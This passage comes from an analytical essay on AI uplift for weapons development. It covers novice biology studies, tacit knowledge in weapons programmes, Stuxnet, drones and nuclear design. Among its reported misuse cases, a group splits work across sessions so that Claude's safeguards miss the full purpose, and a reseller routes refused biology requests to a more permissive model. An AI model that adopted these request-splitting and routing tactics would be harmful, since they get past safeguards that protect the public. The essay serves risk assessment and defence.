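AI gave novices a much clearer advantage in a study without laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants with backgrounds such as English or philosophy answered written questions, alternating between AI help and the internet alone. The other 47 could program, and most did a single long task under one of the two conditions.

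With AI help, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is higher because it is a ratio of odds, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. AI users did better on seven of the eight sets, with the largest gap on a programming task, where they scored 78% and those without AI scored 17%. They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI.

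The exception was a long design task, on which AI users scored 53% and the internet group 58%. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they gave every participant the research paper the task was based on, so there was less for a model to find. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

The models often did better alone than with a novice. On one set of molecular biology questions, they scored 49% alone, while novices using them scored 25%. Nearly 90% of the AI users gave no sign of having trouble with the models' safeguards, so these participants, too, had little need to split their requests.

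### What the two settings can show

The trial's estimate of 1.42 is a ratio of success rates, so it isn't directly comparable with an odds ratio of 4.16. For someone who starts at 5% accuracy, Zhang and colleagues' interval means that AI multiplies accuracy by 2.4 to 5.3, which barely overlaps with the trial's range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI therefore probably helped novices more with the computer tasks. Newer models don't explain the difference, because both studies used much the same generation of models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

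Most of the failures that Rodriguez and colleagues traced in the trial came from a choice that participants could make on a computer, so the evidence doesn't support a clean split in which AI helps with knowledge and manual skill accounts for the rest. The studies also differed in their participants, tasks and scoring, and some people in the computer study already had experience testing language models or writing prompts for them.

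The most important difference between the two studies may be how they were scored. A wrong answer in the computer study didn't affect the participant's score on the next question, but a wrong choice of pieces in the trial spoiled all the bench work that followed. Zhang and colleagues mostly measured whether novices could get good fragments, while Hong and colleagues measured whether novices could carry a chain of steps through to a working product.

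The computer study suggests that novices in a laboratory would go ahead with a bad choice because they are certain it is right and see no reason to stop before starting the bench work. Most AI users (83%) tried to verify what the models told them, but they judged the results poorly. When they said they were 100% confident, they scored only about 45% on average, compared with about 35% for the internet group.

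Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, warns against inferring one ability from a similar one. For example, a model that can spot errors planted in a published procedure may not be able to help someone whose experiment has failed. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) provides some evidence of this gap in AI agents that wrote a plan before each task in a simulated laboratory. Decisions that the plan stated in full earned 87% of the available marks, but decisions that it didn't mention still earned 62%, so a grader who saw only the plan would have misjudged many of the decisions.

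Agents lost marks on 11 decisions that they had planned in full. In nine of these cases, the agent carried out the plan but then misinterpreted its results or made mistakes in writing the report. Agents also had trouble tracing faults. In one task, a measurement came out about 30% too low. Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, tested the measuring tools with water and ruled them out as the cause. It never tested the smallest transfer, which was delivering only about 70% of the sample.

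## Whether the difficulty of laboratory work will last as a barrier

Even with better advice than the models gave in the Active Site trial, a novice would still have to do the work by hand. People who study weapons programmes disagree about how much of a barrier that is. Some expect the need for know-how to keep limiting biological weapons as long as people have to learn it from each other. Others think a novice can learn the necessary part in weeks, and that machines may eventually do much of the rest.

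### Copying a bomb from its description

The case for a lasting barrier draws on the history of nuclear weapons. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argued that bomb designers rely on tacit knowledge, which they pass on by working together. If they all retired without training successors, a country that wanted the weapons again would have to repeat much of the original learning.

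Physicists had expected the atomic bomb to be easy to design. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because its task would be too simple, according to *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi's newspaper summary of their research. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff. In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of an American bomb. Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it.

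More than 20 British scientists had taken part in the original work at Los Alamos. They had to leave their written records behind, but some of them helped write a manual from memory. The British copy still took five years and ended up with a different design, according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, which includes a version of the 1995 article.

MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge several weaknesses in this evidence. Nearly all of the programmes also had to produce their own nuclear material, so nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. The first test by each country after the United States seems to have worked, which is evidence against the view that the knowledge barely spreads. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs made the step faster than the Americans had. Many of the designers who told MacKenzie and Spinardi that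 computers couldn't replace their judgement opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a motive to say so, although the few who supported a ban didn't deny the role of judgement. The well-documented programmes were all meant to produce sophisticated arsenals, so the research doesn't rule out that people prepared to take short cuts could make a crude device fairly quickly.

Dennis draws on much the same history in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), and expects a programme without tacit knowledge to fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but probably not to stop. On this view, the barrier only delays a programme, and anything that speeds up trial and error will shorten the delay.

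### Biological programmes with money and documents

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, extended the argument to biology after interviewing former American and Soviet weapons scientists. The main example in her *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* is a weapon that one Soviet institute designed and another had to produce. The second site received extensive written procedures and samples, but its staff couldn't make the weapon until a team of the original designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site then took three more years of experiments. Reaching production took five years, and the result differed from the original.

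She attributes the delay to who held the knowledge. Some of it belonged to individuals, who may not have known they were doing anything special. Some was communal, spread across a team so that no single member had all of it. When a team breaks up, its members take their personal skills with them, but the communal knowledge tends to disappear. An AI system that has learned from documents would have even less to go on than the second Soviet site, which had samples as well as documents.

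Outside experts also had to learn a great deal. In Hear This Idea's interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a new Soviet institute that needed about five years to develop the expertise, even though it recruited leading civilian scientists and had specialists from another institute to train them. American scientists, who had nobody to learn from, told her they needed about two decades. She adds that experience with one organism helps little with another, so a group that fails and switches has to start learning again.

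The Soviet programme also suffered from rigid central planning, shortages, political interference and secrecy, according to a roundtable on Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016). These pressures led staff to focus on following procedure, and even to fake results. An intermediate check with a faked result catches no faults, so the next team builds on any that exist. Yet the programme produced biological agents by the ton, so bad organisation didn't prevent a determined state from getting much of what it wanted.

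Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had far less success. According to Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge*, it had an estimated $1 billion and a team that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists, but these specialists had no experience of the steps they took on. *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) finds that problems of organisation and know-how held back small programmes as well as large ones, and that secrecy made these problems worse by restricting who could learn from whom. It also lists Aum among the cases in which even the threat of an inspection or police activity could make a programme stop work, move its equipment or destroy its documents and stocks. Secret programmes are therefore vulnerable to the kind of interruption that ruined Tempus's watches.

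Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks AI leaves most of this unchanged. AI provides more written knowledge, but a user without training can't tell which of its instructions are wrong. An expert can judge them better, but must still test them in the laboratory. She also objects that studies of AI concentrate on the early stages of developing a weapon, although the later stages need different skills and somebody has to make all the stages fit together. When she asked former weapons scientists whether terrorists could make a weapon, they first said it would be easy, but they changed their minds after she had them go through the process stage by stage.

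### The case that the barrier is weaker

Brent and McKelvey's RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), argues that safety assessments overestimate the protection that tacit knowledge provides. It proposes breaking this knowledge into smaller capabilities and asking whether an AI model could explain each one. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) summarises the argument as a claim that knowledge stops being tacit once somebody has put it into words.

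Brent and McKelvey's main case is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out difficult chemical syntheses and built a bomb without scientific training. He learned mostly from the internet, chose between alternatives when the instructions didn't fit his circumstances, and worked through repeated unexpected problems. They consider his work more complex than the laboratory techniques used with animal viruses. They also questioned three AI models from 2024 about a biological task and judged the guidance accurate.

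Jia and colleagues at SecureBio accept that expert judgement takes years to acquire, but object to grouping it with measuring a liquid. They rank laboratory skills by how long a beginner needs to learn them.

| Skill | Time to learn |
| --- | --- |
| Manual techniques, such as measuring liquids and working cleanly | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a written procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
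| Recognising common failures that have documented fixes | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to other equipment, organisms or quantities | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic skills, and that many procedures still work despite a fair amount of error. To show that such skills are common, they note that American institutions awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that 7,500 students take part in iGEM each year.

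The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. The Soviet site that spent three years adapting a procedure was using a skill that Jia and colleagues also expect to take months or years. They disagree about which skills a dangerous project requires. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is considering a complete weapon, produced in quantity and with a means of spreading it, while Jia and colleagues are considering the least demanding project that could do serious harm. Both could be right about their own case. Outsiders can't easily settle whether the simplest route is as simple as SecureBio thinks, because detailed evidence for it would be close to a set of instructions.

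### Cases chosen by failure and by success

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley relies on a few programmes, most of which were secret, ended decades ago and pursued ambitious goals. This record can't rule out a moderate chance of success for a small group. If ten groups each had a 26% chance of success, all ten would still fail about 5% of the time. Aum may also be a poor guide to other groups. A commenter on Olvera's essay attributed the cult's failure to freakish incompetence and doubted that it would happen again.

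Brent and McKelvey chose a man who succeeded, and people who tried something similar and gave up usually leave no record. His success proves that an untrained person can do such work, but not how often untrained people succeed. His project was also chemical, and a chemical product, unlike a living organism, doesn't mutate or die if mishandled. The dialogues with AI models tested whether the instructions were correct, not whether a novice could follow them.

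Jia and colleagues' numbers for students have a similar weakness. Most of those students spent years learning from teachers in working laboratories, and an attacker working alone and in secret would have none of that. But the large number of trained biologists also makes the small number of attacks less reassuring. Hundreds of thousands of people already have basic laboratory skills, so if Jia and colleagues are right about the simplest route, attacks have been rare mostly because very few people want to carry one out. The record of attacks can't distinguish this explanation from Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's.

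The case for a lasting barrier would be weaker if an inexperienced team reproduced a demanding but harmless biological process using only documents and AI advice, without a visit from anyone who had done it before. It would be stronger if novices with the best current models, correct instructions and several months still couldn't manage the routine skills. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants the US National Academies or the National Institutes of Health to gather similar evidence by observing what scientists who use AI can do in real laboratories and where they get stuck.

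That evidence will be hard to collect. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts at one of its meetings observed that testing was falling behind what AI systems can do, and that tacit knowledge and variable biological data make the gap harder to close.

### AI as a diagnostician

An AI system could weaken the barrier without teaching manual skill, by supplying some of the checks that biological work lacks. A novice whose experiment has failed can describe what happened, upload a photograph and ask for the likely cause. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center list troubleshooting help as one way language models can replace knowledge that once took decades of experience.

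How much time this saves depends on how good the diagnosis is and how long each run takes. Suppose a six-week run has failed for one of five equally likely causes, and a person can test one cause per run. Finding the right one will take three runs on average, or 18 weeks. If a model's first guess is right 60% of the time, and a wrong guess leaves the other four causes equally likely, the average falls to two runs, or 12 weeks. A laboratory that completed each run in one week would cut the average to three weeks without any diagnosis. If it could also test all five causes at once, it would find the right one in one week.

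Models are probably most useful for the common failures in the middle of SecureBio's ranking, because people have already written down the fixes. Models have less information about failures that nobody has documented. For both kinds, the model depends on what the user notices and reports. Someone who doesn't see that a culture looks wrong won't photograph it, and a photograph can't show an invisible fault. The model may also fail to request the right test, as Opus 5.5 did in *TwinLab-Bench*.

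People disagree about how much a beginner needs an expert's ability to notice problems. Olvera describes researchers who recognise a contaminated culture by a faint smell, or notice that a bubble has distorted a measurement. The same commenter who doubted the lesson of Aum objected that first-year chemistry students learn to look for bubbles. If so, a model can remind the user to check for them. The smell is harder to convey, but a laboratory could test for contamination instead, if someone knew to do so.

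Olvera also suggests that AI systems could watch a person work and comment in real time. This would make some silent failures visible, since the system could point out a slip before the person moved to the next step. It would help less if the camera showed a correct movement but the material was already bad.

### Laboratories that run themselves

Machines have replaced some laboratory skills before. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built the method into a machine, and users now need only training on the machine.

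Buying machines doesn't always remove the need for skill. Iraq bought much of the specialised equipment for its nuclear programme from Western companies, and it had ample computing power and thorough technical literature. By 1991, after roughly 15 years, it still had no weapon, and MacKenzie identifies a shortage of skilled people as a main reason. The case doesn't isolate the effect of skill, because an Israeli air raid in 1981 disabled the reactor that might have supplied the material for a weapon and left Iraq with a harder way to get it.

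Automated biological laboratories have reached a similar stage. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) lists increasingly automated workflows among the sources of recent progress in biotechnology. Olvera explains that such systems can store judgements that an experienced scientist makes without thinking, such as how fast to draw up a particular liquid. But experts have to recalibrate today's systems for each new project. Even the most sceptical biosecurity experts she interviewed expected general-purpose laboratory robots to eventually make expertise easier to transfer.

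In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks showed how quickly an automated laboratory directed by an AI model can improve a procedure. GPT-5 designed batches of experiments, Ginkgo's laboratory ran them, and the model used the results to design the next batch. Over six rounds, they tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells and cut the production cost to 40% below the previous best. The model received about 6,000 results per round, whereas a novice at a bench may get one result and not know what it means.

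The task suited this approach unusually well because the protein glows, so a machine could measure each result quickly, as in the experiments by Kosuri and colleagues. Ginkgo had already built the laboratory, and its staff still had to handle materials and improve procedures. Automation gave the model many more attempts, but they were useful only because each produced a clear number.

In November 2026 OpenAI reported laboratory tests of proteins that its GPT-6 models had helped design for medical and scientific purposes. About 11% of the designs bound to their targets. If each design has an independent 11% chance of binding, someone who makes 26 of them has a 95% chance of getting at least one that binds. A low success rate is therefore not much of an obstacle to someone who can make and test a few dozen designs. Someone who could not test them would have to pick one, and would be wrong about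 89% of the time. Binding is only an early step towards a useful drug, and the later steps take far longer to check.

Few people own an automated laboratory, so most would have to hire one, and its operator can ask questions or refuse. Olvera expects no legitimate automated laboratory to carry out the most dangerous steps, but she notes that this assumes proper regulation, which doesn't exist yet. An operator who sees only one harmless-looking order may also have trouble recognising the project, as an AI developer may when it sees only one harmless-looking question. Still, an attacker who hires a laboratory has to show part of the project to somebody who may recognise it, while a programmer can test code privately on their own computer.

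### Scientists who already have the skills

AI may be more useful to people who are already skilled at laboratory work than to novices, who are the focus of much of the debate. In Kremer's model, help with one step raises the overall chance of success most for someone who is already good at the others. In a June 2025 preprint of their paper, Brent and McKelvey criticised existing benchmarks for overlooking how AI helps people who already have some skill.

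Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse includes five cases in which somebody used Claude for biological research that could also support weapons development. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries, but it describes them as working scientists and doesn't assert that they intended harm. A lack of laboratory skill probably didn't hold them back, although this is an inference from the cases that Anthropic doesn't state. Some of the work involved well-equipped laboratories, and two cases consisted of design work on a computer.

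Claude's help to the scientists varied widely. One scientist exchanged thousands of messages with it over several weeks, but Anthropic's safeguards blocked the work on stronger models. The company judged that the weaker ones gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. In another case, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experiments and statistics. Anthropic had built the safeguards to keep novices from making known weapons, not to stop experts from studying new molecules, so they mostly let the two computer-based projects through.

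One company that resold access to AI systems combined models in a way that resembled the pairing Jones and colleagues had tested. When a biology request was one that Claude would refuse, the company sent it to a more permissive model from a competitor. Its customers were researchers who wanted answers without interruption, so the case is evidence of demand for such a service, not of an attack.

All five cases involved people evading Anthropic's restrictions on where customers can use Claude. Like the hacking cases in the same report, they can't show how common such misuse is or whether novices attempt it. When the company searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

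Even with the full conversations, Anthropic couldn't determine what the work was for. The same experiment can help someone design a vaccine or a more dangerous organism, and the researcher may not know which use the sponsor has in mind. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the organisation behind much of the Soviet biological weapons programme. It employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research because nobody had told them how their work fitted into the programme.

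## Weapons and attacks that do not fit the division

How easily fragments can be turned into a weapon depends on composability and checkability, and the division between software and physical weapons matches these properties only roughly. Code for attacking industrial machinery is software, but running it on an ordinary computer won't show whether it will break a machine. A small drone is a physical object, but its builder can see within seconds whether it flies.

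### Code that has to break a machine

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (D'Ascanio, 2015) reprints parts of a *New York Times* investigation in which participants described the worm as the work of the United States and Israel.

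Stuxnet's developers could test how the worm spread on ordinary office computers, but they also had to know how a centrifuge would react to harmful commands. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2017), by Langner, a specialist in the security of industrial control systems, argues that this took detailed knowledge of the plant's design and operation, which nobody could have obtained just by analysing its network traffic and computer settings.

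The Americans tested the worm on real centrifuges. Libya had bought them from a Pakistani network that also helped Iran, and surrendered them when it gave up its nuclear programme in 2003. According to the *Times*, officials borrowed some for "destructive testing" and spread the work over several national laboratories so that even trusted staff wouldn't guess its purpose. In the tests, the worm waited for days or weeks and then made the centrifuges destroy themselves.

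Outside analysts had Stuxnet's finished code but could not be sure what it had done. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. In an assessment that D'Ascanio also reprints, the Institute for Science and International Security called Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but left the question open, partly because it didn't know how the plant's control system would have responded.

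Iran's centrifuges also broke often without sabotage, which made it hard for an attacker to tell whether an attack had worked, especially one designed to look like ordinary wear. The Americans learned from intercepted communications that the Iranians were mystified, but few other attackers could get that kind of feedback.

### Why this favoured a state

In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay argues that making a cyberweapon that damages machinery is so complex that the ability to do it slightly increases the power of those who are already strong. Many commentators took Stuxnet as proof of the opposite, that the internet helps weak countries and groups against strong ones.

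In *A Cyber Disagreement*, a 2014 exchange of letters with Kello, Lindsay cites a report that the Bush administration authorised $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme. That sum covered more than Stuxnet, but it left out the staff, equipment and experience that the intelligence agencies already had. The Stuxnet attack followed years of planning and reconnaissance. Iran relied on default passwords and had not fixed some publicly known flaws, which suggests that much of the effort went into producing the physical effect and keeping the attack secret.

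In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Slayton (2017) reaches a similar conclusion from a cost-benefit analysis of Stuxnet. Attackers lose some of their advantage when they target physical infrastructure instead of information networks, and Stuxnet very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran. Slayton also counts the attack's value to each side, because an expensive attack can still be worthwhile.

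*More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) quotes an article by Langner, who estimates that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack. He believes the most carefully disguised version required a full working group of centrifuges running on real uranium gas. Attackers who want the victim to know about the attack could do without the disguise, so Langner thinks future attackers may not need a state's resources.

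Langner inferred the need for this test installation from the code, while the *Times* relied on officials who, he notes, were eager to boast. The accounts differ in detail, but both include tests on real centrifuges.

A cruder goal also takes less testing. A criminal who locks a factory's office computers may stop production without knowing anything about its machines. Sabotage is hard to test when the attacker wants a particular physical effect, and hardest when the effect must also look like an accident.

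### What a simulated plant leaves out

AI models have already completed attacks on AISI's simulated industrial control system, Cooling Tower. Such a simulation can show whether an agent reaches the controls and changes a setting, but it can show how a particular pump would respond only if someone has measured similar pumps and built the results into it.

Readers of Schneier's post debated this point in the comments. One asked why the attackers hadn't modelled the centrifuges on a supercomputer. Another replied that this would have given them a second hard software problem, and that they would have needed the real hardware anyway to measure its behaviour. A third, who had worked at a leading centre for fluid dynamics, recalled that it kept several large buildings full of physical models, because researchers have to check a computer model against something real before they can trust it. An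 AI system can help write a simulator, but someone still has to take the measurements.

A simulated plant may also leave out staff and spare parts. Langner thinks workers at Natanz could have heard the later version of the attack if they had taken off their protective headsets near the machines. He also notes that in the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in storage. He estimates that destroying all the running machines at once would have delayed the programme by no more than two years, about as long as he thinks Stuxnet did.

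### Drones and home-made firearms

Small drones are physical weapons with several of the advantages of software. A hobbyist can buy motors, radios, cameras and flight controllers from different manufacturers and connect them in standard ways. Free, open-source flight software runs on many of the controllers. The hobbyist doesn't need to know how the software keeps the drone level, just as the photographer's renamer doesn't depend on how the date reader finds a date.

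The parts can still clash, for example when a heavier camera upsets the balance, but a test flight usually reveals this at once. The controller often records the flight, which helps trace the fault. After a crash, the owner can replace the broken part and keep the rest.

Simulation also works better for drones than for a secret enrichment plant, because developers can easily compare simulated flights with any number of real ones. Developers who test the software in simulation will remove many faults before the first take-off.

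A drone builder can also try again the same day, while a group testing a large rocket may need months to prepare another launch.

These advantages apply to the aircraft, but not to everything it might carry. An explosive is a chemical product that governments commonly control, and a successful flight doesn't show that the explosive will work.

Home-made firearms share some of software's properties. Ammunition comes in standard sizes, people exchange designs as computer files, and a test shot gives an immediate result. But a failure can injure the tester, and one successful shot is weak evidence of how long the gun will last. If each shot has an independent 2% chance of breaking the gun, it has only a 13% chance of surviving 100 shots. AI systems probably help little with simple designs, because enthusiasts already share both the designs and advice on what went wrong.

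### Weapons projects that used Claude

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes six cases involving conventional weapons, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four of them, people used Claude to develop weapons software, although one of these projects consisted largely of documents. The other two involved buying goods and gathering intelligence. According to Anthropic, the people in the four development cases already had access to the hardware and expertise in using it, so Claude mostly supplied the software, which is the easiest part of the project to join and test.

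A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers to develop guidance software for a rocket and longer-range missiles. It adapted an open-source autopilot to its own flight computer and ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. The group split the work across sessions so that no single session showed the full purpose of the work. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the requests.

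This case comes close to a complete decomposition attack, including recombination and a test of the result. The group could check the software in a flight simulation, but it had to launch a rocket to test the whole weapon. The launch seems to have failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why. Testing a new explanation in flight would require another launch.

Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. It banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation tools that could run without Claude.

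A small team in Russia, probably freelancers, used Claude to write software for a swarm of explosive drones. They designed the drones to select targets, including people, and to detonate without a human decision. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards, which let them check whether the code ran on the hardware without risking a drone.

Some parts of such a system are harder to check than others. The team trained image-recognition software to separate "enemy" from "friendly" targets. A drone that picks the wrong target may still fly perfectly, so unlike a crash, the error can go unnoticed unless somebody checks what the drone hit.

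The software in one of the Chinese cases is hard to check for a different reason. The user built about 16 modules to estimate how well jamming would work against an opponent's radars and air defences, and took the software through 12 versions. Midway through, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Such a program can run without errors and still be wrong about a real radar, and its author can't test it on the opponent's equipment. In this respect it is more like plant sabotage than ordinary software.

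Another Chinese user wanted a specification for an anti-torpedo system, a technical proposal of more than 200 pages, and some of the control software. The user had Claude criticise each draft of the proposal in the role of a hostile expert. This criticism could make the proposal more persuasive without showing whether the system would stop a torpedo.

Code is prominent in these cases partly because Anthropic collected them, and Anthropic sees what people do with Claude but not what they do in a workshop. It says its view of the Yemeni programme was limited. The cases can't show how much of a weapons project consists of software, or how much longer the work would have taken without AI.

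In one Russian case, a purchasing manager used Claude to find suppliers and plan shipments through other countries to get around European trade controls. Anthropic notes that such activity is hard to spot because each request for a price or a supplier looks mundane. The main obstacle in this case was getting the physical goods the customer needed, and better code would not have removed it.

### A bomb design without the material

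Access to materials matters even more for nuclear weapons. In the 1960s, the US government's Livermore laboratory ran the Nth Country Experiment to test how far a country that wanted a bomb could get with public information alone. Three physicists who had recently finished their doctorates tried to design one without any classified information (National Security Archive, 2025).

The physicists could use the open literature and get unclassified help with computing. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, because they might have learned from a raised eyebrow that they were on the right track. They therefore lacked the informal feedback that a young designer normally gets from experienced colleagues.

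The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but the team began in the spring of 1964 and finished its design in late 1966, after about three person-years of work. The designers believed they could have completed a simpler design much sooner, but they chose one that was more challenging and had more potential for later development. In April 1967 the design went through a "hypothetical test", in which nothing was detonated. The designers learned only after their final briefing at Livermore that it would have worked, with a force comparable to that of the Hiroshima bomb.

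The experiment is strong evidence that able physicists could produce a credible design from public sources, even before the internet, but weaker evidence about how an ordinary group would do. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the project's report, placed the three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates and doubted that just any three physicists could have succeeded. The three worked at a weapons laboratory, with its library and computers, and recorded possible leaks of secret information both at the laboratory and in published sources.

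The designers thought their weapon was credible without a real test, but they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one. For the simpler weapon, known physics and calculation could replace much of the trial and error. But the experts who confirmed the design already knew how to build bombs, and a country starting from nothing wouldn't have had access to such experts.

The design reportedly contained enough detail for a machine shop to make the parts, but nobody built the weapon, so the experiment did not test whether a new team could make and assemble those parts correctly. The experiment doesn't contradict the history that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe, in which countries took years to copy a bomb even with help from people or documents. Frank himself thought that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that knowledge and understanding were much harder to transfer.

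Producing the plutonium was the largest expense in the project's plans. The report estimated that the reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, at the prices of the time, with a staff of several hundred. If the staff numbered 300, one year of production would take 100 times as much labour as the design. The National Security Archive still considers access to nuclear material the most significant barrier to the spread of these weapons.

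Correct fragments about design do little for a group that can't get the material. If a group has a 1% chance of getting enough, perfect advice about everything else can't raise its chance of success above 1%. Such advice matters far more to a group that already has the material. Scarcity also limits how often anyone can try, since a group with enough material for only one weapon would use it up in a test.

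### Six kinds of weapon compared

The ratings below are judgements about typical projects, and a particular project may differ. For example, a drone that carries explosives depends more on controlled materials than the same drone without them. "Clarity of failure" means how easily the maker can tell that an attempt has failed, even if the cause is unknown. "Cost of a repeat" includes time and materials as well as money.

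| Weapon | Standard parts | Speed of checking | Clarity of failure | Cost of a repeat | Dependence on controlled materials | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary malware | Many | Fast | High | Low | None | The author can run it on a copy of a common system, although the real target may differ. |
| Plant sabotage | Some | Slow | Low | High | Low to medium | The code runs on ordinary computers, but its physical effect depends on equipment like the target's. |
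| Small drones | Many | Fast | High | Low | Low | Commercial parts fit together, and a short flight shows whether they work. |
| Chemical weapons | Some | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | Pure substances behave predictably, but identifying them takes instruments and training. |
| Biological weapons | Few | Slow | Low | High | Medium to high | Living material varies and changes, and a fault may stay hidden for weeks. |
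| Nuclear weapons | Few | Slow | High in a full test | Very high | Very high | Calculation can check a simple design, but a full test uses up material that few can obtain. |

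## Where split requests matter most and which defences follow

The weapon that is easiest to assemble isn't necessarily the one that deserves the most attention. Ordinary malware has parts that join easily and tests that take minutes, but a typical attack with it does far less damage than an epidemic would. A comparison between fields has to combine how often people try, how much the fragments help them, and how much harm a success does:

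added harm = attempts × increase in the chance that the assembled whole works × harm per success

Take two invented fields, with A loosely resembling software and B biology.

| | Field A | Field B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts | 1,000 | 5 |
| Chance of success without the fragments | 0.3 | 0.001 |
| Chance of success with the fragments | 0.6 | 0.002 |
| Harm per success | 1 | 100,000 |
| Added harm | 300 | 500 |

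The fragments double the chance of success in both fields, but they lead to 300 extra successes in Field A and an average of 0.005 in Field B. A study that reports only the ratio therefore isn't enough to rank the fields. Field B ranks higher because of the harm each success does there, and the order reverses if that harm falls below 60,000, since 5 × 0.001 × 60,000 = 300.

The formula holds the number of attempts fixed. If the prospect of help also drew five more people into Field B, the expected number of successes would rise from 5 × 0.001 = 0.005 to 10 × 0.002 = 0.02. The added harm would then be 1,500 instead of 500.

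Records from one developer, Anthropic, give a rough idea of how much the number of attempts differs between fields. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 hacking accounts, which were only some of those that Anthropic banned in a year. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic describes five biological cases from about eight months and doesn't assert that anyone in them intended harm. Both counts depend on what the company looks for and notices.

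Multiplying the factors makes sense for comparing fields, because a weapon that never works does no harm however many people attempt it. It is less suited to deciding which accounts to investigate, because the product would fall to zero for someone who had built working malware but had no known victim yet. Guru and colleagues therefore add their scores for each account.

### Software first or biology first

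One argument for putting software first is that its fragments reliably turn into working attacks. In the example, Field A's 300 extra successes are almost certain. In Field B, the fragments raise the chance of at least one success among the five attempts from 0.5% to only 1%. If the figures are annual, that is about one extra success every 200 years. A developer can soon see whether a new safeguard reduces successes in Field A, but nobody could tell from the record of attacks in Field B.

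The argument for putting biology first is that a single successful attack could be catastrophic. A company can often restore its computers from a backup, but nobody can reverse deaths in an epidemic, and a disease that spreads between people can travel beyond the attacker's target. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology in which 70% of more than 100 national security experts thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. They worried most about biology that could cause a pandemic, and less about chemical attacks. These results show what experts believe and don't measure the risk itself.

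Uncertainty about Field B also tends to raise the average estimate of its added harm. Suppose the fragments are equally likely to increase the chance of success by 0.0001, 0.001 or 0.01. The added harm is then 50, 500 or 5,000, and the average is 1,850, nearly four times the middle estimate. But this calculation can also give too much weight to whoever imagines the worst disaster, because a large enough guess about harm will outweigh any amount of evidence about the other two factors.

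The choice therefore depends mostly on two numbers for biology, the increase in the chance of success and the harm per success, and nobody has measured either well. The evidence on split requests is stronger for software, though that doesn't make software the greater danger overall. AI agents have already carried out whole attacks on simulated networks, while AI help made no measurable difference to how many novices finished the laboratory trial.

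Ranking fields by added harm also isn't enough to decide where to spend money. A measure that removed a third of Field A's added harm would prevent 100 units, and one that removed a tenth of Field B's would prevent 50, even though B has the larger total.

### What evaluators can test

Evaluators, like attackers, can check results more easily in software than in biology. In a cyber test, an agent carries out the attack, and the simulated network shows whether it worked. Nobody can responsibly test a biological weapon that way, so in most biological evaluations a model answers questions or writes a plan, and a grader compares the result with an answer key. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) reviews hundreds of papers in the field and asks how far such scores are from an estimate of real-world risk.

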